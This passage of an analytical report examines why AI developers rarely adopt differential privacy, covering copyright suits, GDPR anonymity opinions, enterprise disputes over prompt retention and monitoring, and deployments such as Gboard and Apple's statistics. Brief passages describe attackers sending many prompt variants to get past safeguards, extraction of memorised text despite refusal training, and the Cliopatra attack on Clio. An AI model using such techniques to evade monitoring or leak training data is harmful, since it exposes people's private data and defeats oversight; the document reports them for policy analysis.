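Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger dataset or placing it early in training, because models can forget text that does not appear again. Neither measure guarantees protection, but developers who already want more data get the benefit of dilution without adding noise.

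Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for others to use. DP-SGD limits what a model learns of both, so a developer who used it would lose rare facts that the law allows the model to learn and still have no useful bound for a famous lyric.

Researchers have proposed a guarantee called near access-freeness, which is closer to copyright law than differential privacy is. It limits how much more likely a model is to produce a given work than a comparison model trained without that work. The guarantee protects each work as a whole, but the developer still has to ensure that the comparison model's training data contained no copies of it. Che and colleagues list near access-freeness among several formal approaches to copyright, alongside research on whether copyright can be treated as a privacy problem.

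### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous avoids GDPR duties for the model itself, such as answering requests to erase personal data from it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024.

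The Board wrote that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the developer must show that the risk of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the risk of a user obtaining such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

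A model that outputs real email addresses in response to a blank header would have difficulty meeting that standard. The membership attack by Hayes and colleagues is a weaker objection, since few attackers would train 128 comparison models to learn whether one document was in the data. But the Board included membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for, along with extraction and reconstruction.

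The Board mentioned differential privacy as an example of a protective training method but did not require it, set a value for ε or say which privacy unit would be enough. A developer can also rely on careful data selection, other technical measures and tests against known attacks.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, by Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), extends the limit that ε sets on an attacker's odds to attacks on many people at once. This brings the limit closer to the Board's test. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of a million customers, each with a random four-digit PIN, and gives each customer a differential privacy guarantee with δ = 0. An attacker guesses each customer's PIN once.

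| ε per customer | Expected number of correct guesses, at most |
|---|---|
| No access to the model | 100 |
| 1 | 272 |
| 2 | 738 |
| 4 | 5,431 |
| 8 | About 230,000 |

A regulator could more easily judge whether 738 correct guesses is an insignificant risk than whether ε = 2 is. However, the calculation assumes that one customer's secret reveals nothing about another's, and it needs a guarantee for each person, so VaultGemma's guarantee for each sequence would not be enough. The bound can also greatly overstate the risk. Swanberg and colleagues cite DP-SGD experiments in which the best reconstruction attacks failed even with ε between 100 and a billion, so a developer could pass a regulator's attack tests with almost no formal guarantee.

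Later guidance has also given developers other ways to comply. In July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, advised developers to document their analysis of whether a model is anonymous and to test it against attacks that try to recover personal data. CNIL also suggested that strong filters around a model could prevent the system as a whole from processing personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A developer who found sensitive personal data in a model could keep the model if removing the data would take disproportionate effort and the data stayed out of the model's outputs. This change would encourage filtering more directly than private training.

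Requests for erasure could create a stronger incentive. Che and colleagues note that such requests rest on the assumption that someone can verify the removal, yet models that had supposedly unlearned a text have reproduced it after light fine-tuning on related public material. A differential privacy guarantee for each person is a possible answer, because it would have limited that person's influence on the model from the start. But no authority appears to have accepted such a guarantee as a substitute for erasure.

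In the United States, NIST's March 2025 guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, are voluntary, and following them gives a company no legal protection. NIST wrote them in response to a 2023 presidential order on AI, which President Trump revoked before they were published. A separate NIST classification of attacks on AI includes memorisation and the reconstruction of training data, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), but it does not require anyone to use a particular defence.

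No major EU or US law appears to require differential privacy for AI training. Europe comes closest to rewarding it, because a strong guarantee could help developers show that a model is anonymous. This incentive is weak while developers can make the same case with filters and tests, but it would be much stronger if regulators stopped accepting tests against known attacks as sufficient.

### Whether a formal claim would help a defendant

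None of the court cases involved a model trained with differential privacy, so its effect on a defence can only be inferred. In the United States, training with differential privacy would probably make it harder for authors to produce the evidence that the claimants in 2025 lacked. In Germany, it might help a developer argue that a work is not in the model. Lawyers at Bird & Bird think models that do not memorise protected works may be in a different position after the Suno ruling, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight*. The developer would still need a lawful way to obtain and copy the works for training.

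A claimant's expert could also point out that a guarantee for single sequences gives almost no protection to a song that appears on 40 websites. A company that had advertised the model simply as "private" might then also face a complaint that it misled customers. Wei and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has already pursued companies over deceptive claims about AI, though mainly for outright scams.

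Google's researchers seem to have been aware of the legal risk when they described VaultGemma. In a footnote to their comparison of memorisation rates, they say they do not mean that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. They write that a model memorises attributes of the data and in certain cases is "statistically able to generate such training data". Google had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that models contain no copy of their training data, and OpenAI had made a similar statement. This distinction resembles the reasoning that succeeded in London, but the Munich court rejected it.

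The *VaultGemma* report could also help claimants who sue over Google's other models, because only the private model in its comparison showed no memorisation. A claimant could argue that Google knew about memorisation and had a method to reduce it, but released the other models without using that method. GEMA made a similar argument against Suno, claiming that the company had known, or should have known, about memorisation since the 2021 extraction study at the latest. Google could reply that private training would have made its products much worse, but it would then have to defend that choice in court, which a developer that had never trained a private model could more easily avoid.

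## What AI customers ask for, and what developers offer instead

Courts and regulators have given developers little reason to adopt differential privacy, but customers could give them one by refusing to buy models without it. In the summer of 2026, many businesses refused a leading model over privacy, and its developer offered new terms within three months. But those businesses objected to the developer storing their prompts, which a guarantee about training data would not have prevented.

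### What chatbot users agree to

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They began with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect whatever else a new user would see. They coded the 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

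All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the only one to ask permission first, but it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. The evidence for Amazon is thin, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot. They write that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists an opt-out for Google.

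The companies also kept chats for a long time. Anthropic kept them for five years, or 30 days for users who had opted out of training. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had read them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The researchers mention differential privacy once, in their recommendations, as one of several technical measures that might help.

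A privacy policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, so the study may overstate how many chats are used for training. It may also miss protections that the companies use but do not describe.

Business customers get better terms than consumers. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. The changes of 2026 widened the gap because they affected only business accounts. OpenAI left its consumer settings unchanged, and Anthropic was already storing consumers' chats.

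As a result, the customers with the most bargaining power are those whose data developers already leave out of training. Developers train on individual users' chats, but those users don't negotiate terms, and most people never change default settings.

### The dispute over stored prompts

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Businesses have to apply for it. Without it, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Even under this promise, Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse.

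Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps every prompt and output for 30 days, including those sent through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's page, not in July as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements, so a company that had negotiated zero retention had to give it up or stay with older models.

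Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each has a 1 in 500 chance of getting past the safeguards, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Anthropic said staff could read stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged them, and that a tamper-proof log recorded every access.

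Many customers did not accept this. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who works closely with Anthropic as saying that companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that AI developers could absorb their know-how. Both companies sell their own AI software, so the warnings also served their interests.

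Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential but said it would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI instead kept its promise of zero data retention for approved customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own prompts and outputs, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of what it finds. The customer can then investigate the alert in its own records and decide whether to show OpenAI anything.

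News of Anthropic's answer leaked the next day. The company then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards together with its next model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic lists the model under 31 August, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered it on 1 September. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, so it must have started well before OpenAI's post, though competition may have affected the timing.

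Anthropic's system also scans conversations that the customer stores under its own encryption keys. Flags go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. The system entered public beta in late November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention until they can switch to the system. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default for everyone else is still 30-day retention, which also applies to Fable 5.2, released in November.

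Although the two companies are rivals, their terms are fairly similar. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models after giving written notice. Its staff may also read content that its software has flagged if the company judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### What the business customers wanted

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the fullest account of what customers ask for. The customers included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Most of them agreed that monitoring was useful, and many already monitored their own staff. They objected to a new outside company holding sensitive data, because they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts. They also wanted their own employees to investigate alerts, since laws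 and regulations limit who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety.

These demands concern who holds the data and who may read it. Anthropic's account mentions no customer who asked for a limit on what a model could memorise. The company was describing its own product, and the talks were about monitoring, so other demands may have gone unreported. But the absence of such a request is easy to explain, because Anthropic had already promised not to train on these customers' data.

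Customers did worry about developers training on their data. Some executives told Forlini they feared their "secret sauce" would reach competitors through a model. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying reporting by The Information, describes large companies that limit which models employees may use and demand assurances about their data. These customers wanted to know whether developers would keep their promise not to train on that data, which differential privacy does not show.

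The new systems do not fully answer it either. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software the developer wrote must still decrypt and read the conversations to scan them. When the article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's design was entirely feasible but difficult to verify.

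### The substitutes for a formal guarantee

Developers and customers have several other ways to protect data, and most of them do not limit what a model can memorise.

| Substitute | What it protects | Whether a customer can verify it | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that excludes data from training | Everything the customer sends | Not without an audit | Useful training data |
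| Opt-out | Later chats of people who use it | No | Little, because few people opt out |
| Removing personal details | Names, numbers and addresses | Only on text the customer cleans itself | Processing, and some useful text removed by mistake |
| Removing duplicates | Text that would otherwise recur in training | Only indirectly, by testing for leaks | Processing, partly repaid by shorter training |
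| Output filters | Text the model would otherwise reproduce | Partly, by trying to get round them | Computing for each reply, and some legitimate answers blocked |
| Confidential computing | Prompts while the provider processes them | Yes, with technical effort | Special hardware, slower updates and harder investigations |
| Open model run by the customer | Prompts and outputs | Yes | Lost sales |

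#### Contracts and opt-outs

A contract that excludes data from training is stronger than any differential privacy guarantee, provided the developer keeps it. If a customer's files never enter training, their contents have no effect on the finished model. For that customer, ε and δ are both zero, and no added noise makes the model worse. A company that can get this promise has no reason to ask for a weaker guarantee such as ε = 2.

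The promise may cover less than it seems to. Both companies collect metadata about how businesses use their products, though they say they do not train on it. Data security experts told Forlini that developers may have subtler ways to learn from customers. For example, engineers might notice that many banks use a model to review loan agreements and then build training exercises for that task. The next model would depend slightly on how the banks had used the earlier one, so ε would no longer be exactly zero. A bank would probably care less about this than about a leaked document, but it could not detect either from outside.

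An opt-out is weaker because the user has to find it. OpenAI labeled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an appeal to guilt. Opting out does not remove earlier chats from models already trained on them, and it does not protect a friend or relative whom another user discusses.

#### Cleaning the data and filtering the output

Software can remove personal details before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to find and mask such details. A hospital could run it on its notes before sending them anywhere and check a sample of the results. Customers can't do the same check on what a developer removed from its own training data.

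Such software also leaves the context in the text. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and how they contracted it. A co-worker who knows the rest of the story could recognise that person without a name.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation and also helps developers by freeing computing power to train on new text. A customer can judge the result only by testing the finished model for leaks.

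Developers can add output filters to a finished model without retraining it. Some also train the model itself to refuse. Anthropic told users that it trains its models not to repeat personal data "even if prompted". The book-extraction experiments showed that such measures can be fragile. Filters also offer no protection once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it unfiltered.

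#### Confidential computing and customer-run models

Confidential computing would let customers check part of what providers promise. A special chip processes data in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, and the customer's software checks the signature before sending anything. If independent experts have inspected that program and found that it stores no prompts, the customer does not have to rely on the provider's word alone, but must still trust the chip's maker and the inspection.

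OpenAI is exploring this approach. Tetali, the engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods provide stronger guarantees than policy alone and that outsiders can audit them. Tetali also lists difficulties, including software updates, appeals and incidents. Every update changes the program, so someone has to inspect it again. Engineers who cannot see a conversation will also find it harder to work out what went wrong. At least one smaller company, Tinfoil, already serves models from sealed hardware.

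A business can avoid having to trust a developer with its prompts by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. This takes more expertise, and the model may be less capable. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the cybersecurity firm Optiv, described the trade-off to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". Developers that sell access to their models lose a sale whenever a customer does this, which is probably why custody of data became a point of competition so quickly.

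Most of these measures protect only the customer. A bank that runs an open model on its own server keeps its prompts private, but the model may still have memorised a stranger's address from the web. The stranger benefits only if the developer removes personal details or duplicates from the training data, or if someone filters the model's output. The stranger is not a customer, so they cannot put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy.

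### Whether buyers will come to ask for proof

Buyers may be satisfied with what they now have. Most census users accepted secret swapping for three decades. In a testimonial on Anthropic's page, a customer, evidently Wells Fargo, writes that the new system "gives us exactly what we asked for". If customers value custody of their data and a promise not to train on it, both companies can now supply these without changing how they train a model.

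The events of 2026 also suggest a less comfortable outcome for developers, in which buyers who have learned to ask for technical controls over stored prompts might go on to ask for proof of data protection in training. In June Anthropic asked customers to trust its staff, access log and deletion schedule, but by September it was offering them their own storage and keys. Another customer on the same page wrote that responsible growth comes down to "architecture, not just policy commitments". Corporate buyers are also better placed to insist than households were in the census, since they pay for the model, employ security experts and own the secrets at risk.

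For differential privacy, the first reading fits the evidence better. Buyers' new demands concern custody of their data. Even if they later insist on proof about training, they would most naturally want it to show that the developer left their data out. An audit of the training records or an attested list of the files used in a run could support that claim.

Differential privacy would need the same kind of check. Nobody can tell from a finished model whether the developer clipped each gradient and added the stated amount of noise, so with either approach the buyer would be relying on a promise about the training run. But excluding a customer's data lowers the model's accuracy only by what that data would have contributed.

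Customers might more plausibly ask for a formal guarantee when keeping the data out of training would defeat the purpose. Several banks might want a shared model that learns from all their fraud cases, or a company might adapt a model to its clients' records and then let those clients use it. Zero retention helps little here. OpenAI does not offer it for its fine-tuning service and keeps the training files until the customer deletes them. Even if OpenAI deleted them immediately, one client could still extract another's details from the adapted model.

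The public evidence about demand is anecdotal, consisting largely of interviews, comments from an anonymous adviser and testimonials selected by a seller. Companies can praise or complain without changing what they buy, so purchasing records would be more informative. The security questionnaires that large buyers send suppliers would show whether buyers had begun to ask for ε, δ and the privacy unit, or still asked only where the data are and who can read them. Contracts would show whether buyers had obtained the right to inspect training records. If the businesses that refused Fable 5 come back once they control their own logs, and ask for nothing more, they probably wanted only that control.

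Prices could distinguish between the two readings more directly. A developer could offer business customers a discount for permission to train on their data, and give only some of them a guarantee covering everything they supplied. If customers with the guarantee accepted a much smaller discount, the difference would measure how much they valued the guarantee. If both groups wanted the same discount, or refused any discount, developers would have no commercial reason to provide the guarantee.

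## Where AI developers have used formal guarantees, and why there

Google requires differential privacy for all the models that suggest and correct words in Gboard, its phone keyboard, although no customer, court or regulator appears to have demanded it. Apple also uses differential privacy to collect usage statistics, and Google uses it to analyze its AI features. These three uses are the best evidence against the forecast that AI developers will never adopt differential privacy.

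### Google's keyboard models

A keyboard app improves by learning from what people type, including passwords and private messages. Since 2017 Google has used federated learning for its keyboard, Gboard, in which phones do the training and send back only changes to the model. The text stays on the phone, but the finished model can still memorise it, so Google later added differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a training process that repeats these steps several thousand times.

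1. The server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own text and clips the resulting change to a fixed maximum length.
3. The server adds up the changes, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model.
4. Each phone waits for a set period, such as 24 hours, before it can take part again.

DP-SGD would not work well here because its privacy accounting relies on random sampling, and Google cannot sample phones at random when it does not control which ones are charging. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, which groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and adds noise to the total of each block. The sum of the first 1,023 rounds contains noise from ten blocks instead of 1,023 rounds. A phone that takes part once can affect up to ten blocks, so each block needs more noise, but the sum still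 has about a third as much noise as it would if noise were added to each round separately.

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the privacy unit is the user, meaning that the finished model should be almost equally likely with or without all of any one person's training examples. In practice the system limits each device's contribution, so someone who types on two phones has weaker protection.

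The first production model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish language model, came out in February 2022. Google reported its privacy loss as ρ (rho) = 0.81, a measure suited to Gaussian noise. The standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of about 9.4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By early 2024 Google had more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at the same δ, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). For Gaussian noise, those values limit an attacker's advantage to about 7 percentage points for the most private model and 66 for the least. Each ε covers one training run, so a person whose phone helps train several models has a larger total privacy loss.

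Having more phones in each round allows a stronger guarantee without making the model less accurate. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones at a noise level of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 at a noise level of 7. The noise in the average change to the model was the same, and so was the model's accuracy, but the larger rounds hid each phone's contribution under 13 times as much noise. Languages with few users benefit less because each phone has to take part more often, which adds to its privacy loss. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone has to take part about once every 153 rounds, or some 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds.

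Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has a formal guarantee. They say that adapting small models to what people type has improved important measures of the keyboard's performance by 3 to 13 percent. That gain comes from using the data, which Google had already done for about five years without a formal guarantee, so access to the data does not explain why Google added one.

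A more likely reason is that Google could by then replace its older keyboard models with differentially private ones without making the product noticeably worse. The models that Xu and colleagues describe are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. VaultGemma is more than 150 times as large as the biggest of them. Learning text that only one person types also does little to improve a keyboard. Google then made differential privacy a condition for launching new models.

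#### A guarantee that outsiders can check

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the system, which Google already uses for Gboard. Phones now upload their training text in encrypted form. Sealed hardware on Google's servers holds the keys and releases them only to programs listed in a public log. Outside experts can read those programs and confirm that they add the stated noise, a check that buyers of an ordinary private model don't have.

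The new system also wastes less of the privacy budget. In the old one, phones came and went unpredictably, so a phone that trained the Spanish model could take part again after 313 rounds, although there were enough phones to allow a gap of about 647. Google can now collect all the uploads first and space each phone's turns as widely as possible. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy at smaller values of ε.

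Daly and colleagues acknowledge that sealed hardware has known security weaknesses. A successful attack could now expose the text itself, which the old system never sent to a server.

### Apple's statistics and AI features

Apple has used differential privacy since 2016 to collect usage statistics, such as which emoji people use. Each phone adds noise before it sends anything, so Apple never receives the exact answer. Users don't have to trust Apple as much as they would if its server added the noise, but the statistics are much less accurate. If a million people answer a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 1.4 when a trusted server adds the noise and about 960 when each phone randomises its own answer. Raising ε to 4 reduces the second figure to about 138, which helps explain why Apple chose large values of ε.

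Those budgets drew criticism early on. Apple at first disclosed few details, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues analysed the Mac's software in 2017. They found that each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but that one computer's reports could add up to 16 a day, and the budget reset daily. By the end of that year Apple had published settings for individual features, such as ε = 4 for emoji.

A later Apple paper, *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), proposes adding less noise by combining reports from many devices so that no one sees any single report. This would bring the accuracy closer to that of a trusted server.

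In April 2025 Apple extended the approach to its AI features. To improve email summaries, it writes artificial messages and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of people who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these with a few recent emails, then sends Apple a noisy report of which artificial message is closest. Apple learns which messages are most realistic overall and can use them for training. It uses similar noisy reports to find popular requests for custom emoji. In both cases the guarantee covers the reports Apple uses to guide development, and Apple does not train on the emails themselves.

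### Analysing how people use AI

Developers want to know what people do with AI products, and they usually need only totals, which can have much stronger guarantees than trained models. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 0.315 for Google's published list of words missing from Gboard's US English dictionary.

Google has applied the same idea to Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system. Users who have agreed to help improve the app upload encrypted transcripts to sealed hardware, where a small language model sorts them into topics, such as reminders or business meetings. The system adds noise to the topic counts and releases only those noisy counts, with an ε of 1 per user.

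The noise protects people whatever the language model does. Even if an analyst asked whether a transcript mentions a particular woman's illness, her recordings could change the published counts only slightly.

Anthropic analyses chats with Claude using Clio, a tool it described in December 2024. Clio has a language model summarise conversations and group them by subject, then drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining summaries for personal details. These steps make leaks less likely but give no formal guarantee, because one person's chats could determine whether a group appears or what its summary includes. Researchers have since developed an attack called Cliopatra that extracts private information from this kind of output. Desfontaines describes the attack as a consequence of not using "robust notions" of privacy.

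A formal alternative for chatbots exists, at least as research. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists a differentially private framework, dated December 2025, for learning how people use chatbots. The listing does not show that Google uses the framework for Gemini.

### Artificial text in place of user data

Some developers train on synthetic data, artificial text that resembles what users write. Much of it has no formal guarantee and may not need one. Xu and Zhang describe asking a large language model to imagine someone messaging their family. The model has no access to any Gboard user's text, so it cannot leak any, though it may repeat something it memorised from the web. Training first on such text made next-word predictions 22.8 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than training first on ordinary web text. Google still found it critical to do private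 training on real typing before launching the small models.

Developers use differential privacy when real data guide the artificial text. Google's small keyboard models, trained with a formal guarantee, help score artificial sentences by how closely they resemble real typing. Higher-scoring sentences then count for more when Google trains the larger model that proofreads users' messages. The guarantee for the typed text still holds for the larger model, because later calculations on a private model's output cannot weaken it. Google can therefore use private data to improve a large model while adding noise only when it trains a small one.

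A more ambitious method is to train the large model privately on user text and have it write the synthetic data. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still called doing this in sealed hardware a "highly promising frontier" and said the hardware had mainly been used in production for analytics. By September 2026, Google was also using the hardware to train keyboard models.

### Search data that Google must share

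The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competing search engines and to anonymise the data about its users. Neither Google's dataset nor the rules that replaced it provide a differential privacy guarantee, although this looks like a good opportunity to use the method. The law requires anonymity, the people to protect are clearly the users who typed the queries, and Google has more experience with differential privacy than almost any other company.

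Google at first released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. According to the trade site PPC Land's summary of the European Commission's decision, this rule removed between 90 and 100 percent of distinct queries. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired only a small sample.

The Commission imposed its own method on 16 July 2026. Google must delete account names, exact times and other identifying details. It must also break each query into words, names, addresses and similar items, and drop any query containing an item that 50 or fewer users have typed. This rule removes only 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries. Google must also drop unusually long queries. Each remaining query must belong to a group of at least 1,000 users with the same language, type of device and region or country.

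Contracts provide the rest of the protection. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, recipients may not try to identify anyone, combine the data with other datasets or train general-purpose AI models on the data. Independent auditors must check each recipient before it receives any data and at least once a year afterwards.

Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the method, writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* (2026) that the method was not meant to provide a formal guarantee like differential privacy. He says such a guarantee would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility". This is because competitors can already answer common queries and most need rare ones. Between 80 and 90 percent of distinct queries over 13 months were each made by only one user. If a dataset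 contains one of these queries word for word, it is there only because of that person, so no useful ε is possible.

The Commission accepted a small remaining risk instead. It asked whether an attacker could reliably find a chosen person's searches, identify who typed a randomly chosen query, or identify many people using simple methods. The tests are sensible, but they depend on what attackers can do today. The Commission plans to review the rules every two years.

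#### The dispute over the method

In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* (2026), Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the April draft for checking the parts of a query separately, since every word may be common even when only one person has ever typed the combination. They recommended k-anonymity for the whole record, so that several people would share every released combination of query and other details. The final rules greatly enlarged the groups but still do not check the whole combination, so the criticism still applies. The researchers' proposal would alter or remove many more of the rare queries that competitors want.

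Google also criticized the draft. Its scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii, who co-wrote the paper by Amin and colleagues on the practical problems of differential privacy, told the Commission that a Google team had broken the scheme in two hours (The Next Web, 2026). The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, ignored the contracts and picked the worst cases. But it tightened some rules in response to Google's tests, for example by removing the addresses of advertisers' pages.

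Google had a commercial reason to prefer strict anonymisation here, because its competitors would bear the downsides. But its alternative in May used thresholds and replaced rare queries with similar common ones, rather than using differential privacy.

### What the cases have in common

The next table compares these cases with the 2020 census and the research model VaultGemma, both from earlier sections, and with the training of leading AI models on web text. "Data otherwise unavailable" means that the organisation or the recipient could not readily use the data without some special protection.

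| Case | Clear privacy unit | Narrow task | Data otherwise unavailable | Outside pressure | Published ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard language models | Yes, the user | Yes | Partly, since federated learning already gave access | None apparent | 0.994 to 13.69 |
| New words for Gboard | Yes, the user | Yes | Yes | None apparent | 0.315 |
| Apple's usage statistics | Yes, a device for one day | Yes | Yes, by Apple's choice | Researchers' criticism after launch | 4 for emoji |
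| Topics in Recorder | Yes, the user | Yes | Yes | None apparent | 1 |
| 2020 census | Yes, the person | Yes, a fixed set of tables | No | Legal duty of confidentiality | 19.61 |
| VaultGemma | Only a stretch of text | No | No | None apparent | 2 |
| Anthropic's Clio | Yes, the account | Yes | No, Anthropic holds the chats | None apparent | No formal guarantee |
| EU search data | Yes, the user | No, competitors need rare queries | Yes, for competitors | Law requires anonymity | No formal guarantee |
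| Leading models trained on web text | No | No | Mostly no | Lawsuits and data protection law | No formal guarantee |

Apart from VaultGemma, every case with a formal guarantee has a clear privacy unit and a narrow task. A narrow task helps because the organisation can use patterns that many people share and ignore what is peculiar to one person. For search data, the privacy unit was clear and the legal pressure was strong, but the recipients wanted the rare details that differential privacy hides. Outside pressure was therefore not enough to produce a guarantee and, judging by the keyboard models, is not always necessary.

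Even a clear unit and a narrow task don't always lead a developer to offer a formal guarantee. Anthropic's Clio does much the same job as Google's Recorder system, but only Google offered one. This may be because Anthropic already holds the conversations, while Google needs users to send transcripts from their phones, though the companies also differ in how much experience they have with differential privacy.

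Training on web text meets neither of the common conditions, because developers have no list of the people the text is about and customers want a model that knows rare facts. Developers can also get most of the text without offering a guarantee. VaultGemma shows that a developer can still train with a guarantee if it protects stretches of text rather than people and accepts a much weaker model, but Google released it for research, not to replace a leading product.

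These comparisons rest on few cases, and four of the six with a formal guarantee come from Google. Google employs many differential privacy researchers, and their influence may explain its use of formal guarantees in keyboard models as much as the nature of the task does.

The public record also probably under-represents abandoned projects and embarrassing values of ε. Organisations usually describe their own projects, and the practitioners studied in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) thought that making their choices public would take effort and carry risk. The study's registry, built from public accounts, has 21 entries, and another survey found at least 42 deployments.

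Without data on the projects that did not adopt differential privacy, nobody can work out how often suitable conditions lead to adoption. The 42 known deployments would mean an adoption rate of 84 percent if 50 projects had a clear privacy unit and a narrow task, but about 4 percent if 1,000 did.
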